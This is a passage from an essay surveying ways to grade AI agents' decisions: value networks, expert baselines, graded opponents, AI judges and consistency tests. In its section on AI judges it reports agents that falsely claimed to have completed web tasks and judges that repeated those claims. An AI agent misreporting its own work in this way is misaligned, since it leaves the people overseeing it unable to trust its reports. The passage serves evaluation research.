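For Rush Hour, Wang and colleagues replaced the exact solver with a value network trained without the solver's distances. They first trained the network through play, with a reward for solving the board and a small penalty per move. They then refined it by training it to predict the values obtained by looking one move ahead, and added a small penalty for each occupied square between the red car and the exit. By the end of training, the language model trained with this network performed only slightly worse than the one trained with the exact solver, and better than the models trained with the other methods.

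So training can work with imperfect values, at least in this game. Rush Hour is a favourable case because the network could practise for three million steps on a fully visible 6×6 board with known rules. The test compared how well the language models played, so it doesn't show how often the network graded a single move correctly. A model can have a high overall success rate even if many of the grades were wrong. Similarly, the value network in *VinePPO* explained most of the variance but couldn't rank the next steps.

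### What the gains outside games mean

Wang and colleagues then tested the game-trained models on ALFWorld and WebShop without further training. Averaged over the three games, CAST raised success on ALFWorld from 30.2% to 37.9% and on WebShop from 18.8% to 22.7%. Training with DAPO on the same games left ALFWorld almost unchanged, at 30.4%, and lowered WebShop to 16.6%. So training with the solver's credit helped the model outside the games in a way that training on wins and losses alone did not. But after Minesweeper training, DAPO did slightly better than CAST on ALFWorld (35.2% against 33.9%).

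In one recorded example, the task was to buy a solid-wood sofa table in walnut for under $260. The untrained model bought a brown table on a page with no colour options. The model trained on Sokoban opened an unsuitable table, rejected it, searched again and selected walnut before buying. It may have learned to check before an irreversible step, which is also useful in Sokoban, but a single chosen example can't establish that this habit caused the average gain.

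The transfer from Sokoban to ALFWorld and WebShop is evidence about training, but it doesn't give an evaluator a value for each step. No solver scored any step in either environment, and the reported gains there come from outcome grading.

Both environments are simulations, so an evaluator could use them to test a learned grader. The evaluator could restore selected steps, run a few hundred continuations of each option with a stated agent, and check whether the grader ranks the options in the same order as the results of those runs.

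## Can experts, AI judges or consistency tests replace the solver?

Replaying a task takes hundreds of rollouts per step, and evaluators can't reset a real customer or a live website. They can instead compare the agent with human experts, play it against opponents of known strength, have an AI judge read the record, or check whether the agent's own answers contradict each other. These methods require fewer resources or are easier to apply than replays, but none of them calculates the value of an action.

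### Agreeing with experts and outperforming them

The simplest way to use experts is to ask which option they prefer and count how often the agent agrees. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) does this with proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers compared pairs of proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs for which the researchers were strongly confident in their preference. Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, with a standard error of about five points, so it probably did worse than the researchers and somewhat better than chance.

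Agreement with experts stops being a good score once the agent is about as good as they are. Guid and Bratko's formula for matching an engine's moves also applies to matching experts' choices, with only one wrong option. If the experts pick the better of two proposals 80% of the time and the agent's errors are independent of theirs, an agent as good as the experts agrees with them 68% of the time. An agent that is always right agrees with them only 80% of the time, while a program that copies their preferences, mistakes included, scores 100% despite being right 80% of the time. Riis raised the same objection to grading chess champions with Crafty.

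*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing the results that experts and models achieve. It is designed to measure how well a model chooses experiments and draws conclusions from them, separately from how well it writes code. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes each experiment in words. A second model, the Coder, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports what happened. Human experts and models all work with the same Coder, Claude Opus 4.8, which isn't told whether it is working for a human or a model. One AI monitor rejects experiment descriptions that dictate code or leave research decisions to the Coder, and another rejects reports that contain research advice or hidden test scores.

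The benchmark has eight tasks in AI research, which Jaffe and Sherburn keep secret so that models can't train on them. They published one unused task as an example. In it, the Researcher must choose 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages, so that a small model trained on them predicts new text in all nine as well as possible. A sensible first experiment gives each language an equal share of unfiltered text, as a baseline for later choices. Each attempt may use 40 hours on one graphics processor.

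Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts with relevant research experience, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the reference. They then compared how much computing time the expert and the model needed to reach the same score $y$, which is the final score of whichever did worse:

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{C_{\text{expert}}(y)}{C_{\text{model}}(y)}.$$

Whichever did worse, the model or the expert, counts as having used the full 40 hours. If a model passes the expert's final score after 20 hours, its multiplier is 2.

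| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final result relative to experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |

Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one task, so their figures cover the other seven. In the last column, 0 is the score of a deliberately weak solution and 1 is the score of the best expert's solution. Opus 5.5 finished only 14% above the experts but reached their level in less than half the computing time. The comparison favors the experts in one way, because each model's score is the average of six attempts per task while the experts' score is the best of about three. But the experts could not use AI to design or interpret experiments.

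This measure still works when the agent surpasses the experts, because the scores come from test data, not the experts' opinions. But it needs new references over time, because a model's multiplier stops rising once the model passes the best expert's score. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare recent models with Claude Opus 5.0 and then convert the ratio into expert units. For example, if Opus 5.0 were 1.3 times as efficient as the experts, a model 1.5 times as efficient as Opus 5.0 would have a multiplier of about 2. The conversion adds uncertainty, because the ratio between two references varies up to ninefold across tasks.

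Even a multiplier of 2.3 doesn't show how close the model is to the best possible researcher. The gap to the best known attempt is only a lower bound on the gap to the optimum, and it grows whenever somebody finds a better attempt. The multiplier is also calculated over a whole series of experiments, so it can't separate a badly chosen experiment from a well-chosen one that failed by chance, since both use up hours. Jaffe and Sherburn had to read the records to find out what went wrong. The people who made the strongest human attempts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any gain smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

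TasteVal does measure true regret for one decision. At the end, the Researcher picks one of its submissions as official without seeing the test scores. The evaluator has all the scores, so it can subtract the chosen submission's score from the best one. The weakest and strongest models had the smallest regrets. The weakest models' regrets may have been small because their submissions were all about equally poor, so a bad choice lowered their score only slightly.

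Jaffe and Sherburn also tested models' judgement against known answers by having them predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. A naive guess is that the next score will equal the last. The best models closed about half the gap between the error of that guess and the error that random variation makes unavoidable.

All of this requires a numerical measure of success. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to be sure the drop is real. The owner of the faulty invoicing program can't supply such a score.

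### Opponents of known strength

In *BotzoneBench*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared language models with game-playing programs from Botzone, an online platform where people enter programs in competitions. They arranged the programs into levels for each of eight games, including chess, two-player Texas hold'em and mahjong. Level 0 makes random legal moves, and each higher level typically wins 70 to 90% of its games against the one below. A language model moves up when it wins at least half of its games against a level, not counting draws. The programs stay the same, so an evaluator can rate a new model without rerunning the old ones.

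Every model plays from each seat equally often and gets the same sequence of shuffles, as in duplicate bridge. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best in most games. It reached level 5 in the board games Gomoku and Ataxx, where the four other large models stayed at level 3, and it beat the highest level in hold'em.

These ratings still grade outcomes, so they need many games. In a match of 32 games without draws, a model with a true win rate of 40% would reach the 50% mark about one time in six. Wide gaps between levels can also hide differences in skill. In chess, four of the five large models beat the random player but won no games against level 1, while GPT-5.2 beat level 1 but won none against level 2. A model that narrowly lost every game against the next level would get the same rating as one that lost its queen in every game.

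The hold'em levels have the opposite problem, because Botzone has few strong poker programs. Beating the best of them is weak evidence of a player's skill. One Gemini model did beat the best of them, but a later version, Gemini 3.1 Pro, lost about 31 big blinds per hundred hands to GTO Wizard AI.

Levels also rely on strength being a single quantity, so that a player who beats level 4 would also beat level 3. The Go attacker that beats KataGo but loses to amateurs is an extreme exception. Li and colleagues reduce this risk by using several differently built programs per level in games where enough are available.

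Software repair has no opponent, so the closest equivalent would be a set of tasks of known difficulty, and it too would grade only results. A solver or engine could directly grade many of the 177,047 game decisions that *BotzoneBench* recorded. In tic-tac-toe, Qwen3-235B drew 31 of 32 games against an optimal program and lost one. Its rating doesn't show which move lost that game, but a tic-tac-toe solver would find it immediately.

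### How often do AI judges agree with people?

AI judges are the most common substitute for a solver in grading agents that use websites, phones and computers, because they can read the record of any attempt. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 of them on 1,302 attempts at web tasks that experts had marked as successes or failures. No judge had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the attempts each one called successful were failures according to the experts. Two experts marking the same attempts agreed 89.3% of the time.

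The judges often accepted what agents wrote about their own actions. One agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and then said it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and passed the attempt. Another agent had to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon on the box. It found the cereal but never bought it, yet the judge wrote that the agent had made the purchase.

Such errors can change which agent looks better. On one set of web tasks, the experts passed 42.3% of GPT-4o's attempts and 33.3% of Qwen2.5-VL's. With GPT-4o as the judge, the rates were 50.0% and 52.6%, which put Qwen ahead. The benchmark's fixed rules also put Qwen ahead, by 29.5% to 25.6%. Those rules failed many successful attempts for trivial reasons, such as when an agent answered in a full sentence but the rule accepted only the name of a national park.

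Newer judges agree with people more often. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, collected 931 attempts at phone tasks. Their best judge, Gemini 3 Flash given up to 48 screenshots per attempt, matched the final human verdict in 90.9% of cases. Pairs of human annotators had agreed in 88.4% before discussing their differences. *iPrefBench* (2026) reports 97% agreement on 100 attempts at personalised phone tasks, but only one person marked each attempt, so the paper doesn't show how often two people would have agreed.

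These figures come from different tasks, and precision also depends on how often the agents succeed. Suppose a judge correctly labels 90% of successes and 90% of failures. If half of all attempts succeed, 90% of the attempts it passes are real successes, but if only one in ten succeeds, that share falls to 50%. A judge that works well on easy tasks may be unreliable on the hard ones that developers care most about.

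### From whole attempts to single steps

To grade decisions, a judge needs to assess each step. A written scoring guide can help by separating the process from the outcome. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes a judge that scores both. If an agent finds the right product but a login page stops it from adding the product to the cart, the agent gets full marks for process but fails on outcome.

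The hard part is scoring the process accurately. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested this on 305 computer tasks, split into 2,814 subgoals that the agent must complete in order. For each step of an attempt, annotators recorded which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress and whether it completed the subgoal. The table compares the best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, with a second human. The scores are macro-F1, which gives "yes" and "no" answers equal weight, so a judge can't score well by always giving the more common answer.

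| Question about the step | Second human | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which subgoal is the agent working on? | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Did the step complete the subgoal? | 97.6 | 94.3 |
| Did the step make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Is the subgoal feasible? | 91.6 | 61.9 |

The judge was nearly as good as people at identifying what happened, but it was much worse at deciding whether a step helped, which is the question closest to regret. It also struggled to recognise impossible subgoals. People marked the subgoal as infeasible in 15.3% of cases, so a judge that always answered "feasible" would score about 46, not very far below this judge's 61.9. More reasoning made the problem worse, with GPT-5.6 Sol calling the subgoal infeasible in 9.7% of cases without reasoning and 5.1% at the highest reasoning setting.

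The paper suggests that these two questions are partly subjective. If a step adds a feature to a program but also introduces a bug, sensible judges could disagree about whether it made progress. A solver would settle this by calculating whether the step raised or lowered the chance of finishing.

Showing a judge one step at a time doesn't necessarily help either. *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, compared a judge that saw the whole record with one that looked at each screenshot separately. The second judge counted a requirement as met if any screenshot showed evidence of it. It agreed less with people, mainly because it was too lenient. For example, if an agent filled in a form correctly and later cleared it, this judge would still give it credit.

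### What should the judge know about later events?

Seeing the whole record can also mislead a judge, because it reveals what the agent couldn't have known at the time. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examined 499 attempts to find the files that a software issue affects. The same judge, using the same scoring guide, systematically changed which steps it blamed when it could see the later steps.

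Later steps depend partly on the step being judged, and partly on the task's difficulty and chance. If an agent makes a reasonable search, gets an unhelpful result and then gets lost, the judge may grade the search lower because of what followed. He et al. argue that a fair grade for the search can use only what came before it. They also tried to measure each step's true effect by replaying the task, but the effects were too small to detect with a practical number of replays. So their experiment shows that the judge's verdicts depend on later events, but not which verdicts were right.

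Hindsight can also correct a mistake by the judge. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) measured how a judge's ranking of the actions in an attempt changed as it saw more of the record. When the judge saw the full record, actions moved an average of 3.3 places from their ranks when it saw only the preceding steps. In one household task, the judge first gave a low score to opening the microwave. It raised the score to 0.66 once the record showed the agent heating a mug, and to 0.76 with the full record. The agent may well have known why it was opening the microwave, in which case the judge learned from hindsight something the agent already knew.

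An evaluator can run the judge twice, once with only the earlier steps and once with the full record, and have a person review the steps whose grades change most. But knowing the outcome also biases people. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 people, repeated Baron and Hershey's bypass case. On the same scale from −3 to 3, the decision's average rating was 1.66 when the patient lived and 0.88 when he died. The survey also seems to have stated an 8% death rate for the operation in the version where he lived and 2% in the version where he died, so people apparently rated the safer decision lower.

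### Testing judges where the answer is known

When people are wrong, a judge's agreement with them doesn't show that the judge is right. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) therefore uses a simulated customer-support desk in which every error is known. A fixed program handles each case correctly. A second program then makes one change, such as issuing a refund without checking whether the customer is eligible, and runs the altered case. The test used 300 faulty records produced this way and 100 correct ones.

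One judge, a version of Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, saw only the customer's request and the final reply. On four types of fault that didn't change the reply, it flagged 34 to 76% of the faulty cases. That looks like partial success, but it had nothing to go on, and it flagged the correct versions of the same cases just as often. Mohammadi recommends reporting the difference:

$$\Delta = \text{flag rate on faulty cases} - \text{flag rate on their correct versions}.$$

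For those four types, $\Delta$ was zero. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct cases. It was poor at catching invented promises in the reply, with a $\Delta$ of 0.18. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, found 99% of the faults but also flagged every correct case.

These are small, old models, and a program chose the faults. Agents make other kinds of mistakes, and a judge may miss them even if it catches every skipped eligibility check.

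Chess is a harder test because the judge has to estimate values. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) had six language models score chess positions in centipawns and compared the scores with Stockfish's. The most accurate, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was off by 330 centipawns on average. To grade a move, a judge has to compare the positions before and after it. The paper also tested this, using pairs of positions one move apart whose Stockfish scores differed by at least 80 centipawns. GPT-5.1 did best, but its estimates of the change were still off by 298 centipawns on average. With errors that large, a judge can't reliably tell a sound move from a major blunder. Five of the six models answered without reasoning first, and all six date from 2025, so current models may do much better.

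### Judges that are weaker than the agent

Cheaper judges generally make more errors. In *OSWorld-Pro*, GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest of the three models tested, was almost as good as GPT-5.6 Sol at recognising completed subgoals, but scored only 52.8 at judging whether a step made progress. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) had eight models choose the better of two answers, then choose again with the order swapped. The weakest judge changed its verdict in 32.0% of cases, and even MiniMax-M2.7, a much stronger judge, did so in 14.7%.

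Guid and Bratko showed that even a weak chess engine can rank strong players correctly if its errors are independent of theirs. An AI judge that reads the agent's explanations violates this condition, because persuasive explanations can mislead it. A weak judge may also penalise a good step because it doesn't understand the reason for that step.

Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Three independent judges that are each right 80% of the time reach a correct majority about 90% of the time. In Mohammadi's test, a majority of three verdicts from the same model had a $\Delta$ of 0.81, compared with 0.83 for a single verdict, because the model tended to repeat its errors.

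### Looking for contradictions

Swapping the order of two answers and asking the judge again is a consistency test. If the judge picks a different answer the second time, one of its two verdicts must be wrong, unless the answers are equally good. The evaluator can detect this error without knowing which answer is better. The same idea works for any agent whose answers to related questions should be consistent with each other.

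Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr applied it in 2023 to the chess engines Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish, as Hu and colleagues recount. They used four checks:

- When a player has only one legal move, making it should not change the value of the position.
- If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board should not change its value.
- Exchanging the two sides' pieces should not change the value for the player to move.
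- An engine's score should change little after the move that the engine itself recommends.

Both engines failed all four checks on some positions. A later study found that Stockfish contradicts itself much less when it searches more deeply.

A contradiction also gives a minimum size for the error. If two positions have the same true value $v$ and the agent scores them $E_1$ and $E_2$, then

$$|E_1-v| + |E_2-v| \ge |E_1-E_2|,$$

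so the average error is at least half the gap. An agent that gives the same position +300 and −100 in two orientations is wrong by at least 200 centipawns on average, whatever the right score is.

Hu and colleagues ran such checks on their six language models, with 500 pairs of positions for each. The models did best when the only change was from standard chess notation to a description in words. GPT-5.1's two scores were then within 300 centipawns of each other in 97.4% of pairs. All six did badly when the board was rotated 180 degrees, and none gave scores that close in more than 10.6% of pairs. The models often rejected a rotated position as illegal instead of scoring it, and in 818 cases their output wrongly stated that one side had more than one king.

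The average gap can be misleading because it covers only pairs in which the model gave both positions ordinary scores. After rotation, Claude Sonnet 4.5's average gap was 627 centipawns over 48 pairs, and GPT-5.1's was 2,531 over 366 pairs. In most of the pairs left out of Claude's average, Claude gave at least one position a score that meant a forced mate. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the share of consistent pairs as well as the average gap. They asked each question only once, so random variation may explain some of the gaps.

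### Contradictory forecasts

Consistency tests are well suited to forecasts of real events, because the right answers may not be known for years. Arbitrage can measure the size of a contradiction as the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster at the forecaster's own odds.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that a law will pass, a 50% chance that a court will strike it down if it passes, and a 25% chance that both will happen. The first two numbers imply that the third should be 15%. A trader can make three bets:

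1. Sell a ticket that pays $1 if both events happen, for $0.25.
2. Buy half a ticket on the law passing, for $0.15.
3. Buy a ticket on the court striking the law down, for $0.50, with a refund if the law doesn't pass.

The trader has spent a net $0.40. If the law fails, the refund is $0.50. If the law passes and survives, the half ticket pays $0.50. If the court strikes it down, the two tickets pay $1.50 and the trader owes $1. The trader makes $0.10 in every case, which is the difference between 25% and 15%.

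If the forecaster corrects the third number to 15%, the guaranteed profit disappears, but the forecasts may still be bad. If laws of this kind pass 90% of the time, 30% is a poor forecast even though it is consistent with the others.

### Consistently wrong

A chess program can also pass symmetry tests and be completely wrong about a position. A program that only adds up the values of the pieces passes these tests because it gives the same score when the board is reflected or rotated, the opposite score when the colours are swapped, and the same score whether the position is given in notation or as a description. But if White is a rook ahead, it scores the position at +500 for White even when Black can give checkmate on the next move.

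Hu and colleagues measured a milder case. Kimi K2 Turbo was the most consistent model when the board was reflected from left to right, with an average gap of 95 centipawns between its two scores. By the inequality above, its average error was at least about 47 centipawns. Its scores for the original positions differed from Stockfish's by an average of 396. The consistency test revealed only about an eighth of the error, because most of it was the same in both versions.

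For the invoicing repair, an evaluator could rename the customers, reorder the files or describe the fault in different words, then check whether the agent still finds the right function. A different patch would not be a contradiction, since many patches may be equally good. Consistency tests therefore work best on an agent's factual answers and predictions, such as which function contains the fault or how likely a patch is to pass the tests.

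### What the substitutes cost

The table gives one example of the cost of each method.

| Substitute | Example of cost | What it can detect | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert attempts | $9,123 per attempt in TasteVal | Whether the agent gets better results, or gets them sooner | The distance to the best possible result |
| Graded opponents | 32 to 64 games per opponent | Overall strength, up to the strongest opponent | Weaknesses that these opponents don't exploit |
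| AI judges | About $0.80 per attempt with the best judge in *OSWorld-Pro* | Skipped checks and unfinished tasks | Whether a plausible step actually helped |
| Consistency tests | Two questions per test | Contradictions, which prove that an answer is wrong | Errors that are the same in both versions |

In TasteVal, an average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, about a thirtieth of what an expert's attempt cost. The difference is larger for grading attempts than for making them. The annotators for *OSWorld-Pro* needed more than 5,000 hours, which would cost more than $100,000 at $20 an hour. GPT-5.6 Sol judged the same tasks for about $250.

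An evaluator can combine the two by having an AI judge mark every attempt and experts mark a random sample. Suppose the judge passes 60% of 1,000 attempts. In a random sample of 100, the judge passes 58% and the experts pass 50%. The judge's pass rate is therefore about eight points too high, and subtracting eight from 60% gives a corrected pass rate of 52%. This is the same control variate method used in poker, with the judge's verdicts in place of the value estimate. If the judge and the experts disagree on 10 of the 100 attempts, the standard error is about three points, compared with five for the experts' sample alone. Without the judge, experts would have to mark about 250 attempts to get the same precision.

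The correction applies only to the average, so it doesn't show which of the judge's 600 passes were wrong. It also treats the experts' verdicts as correct, including any that the outcome influenced.
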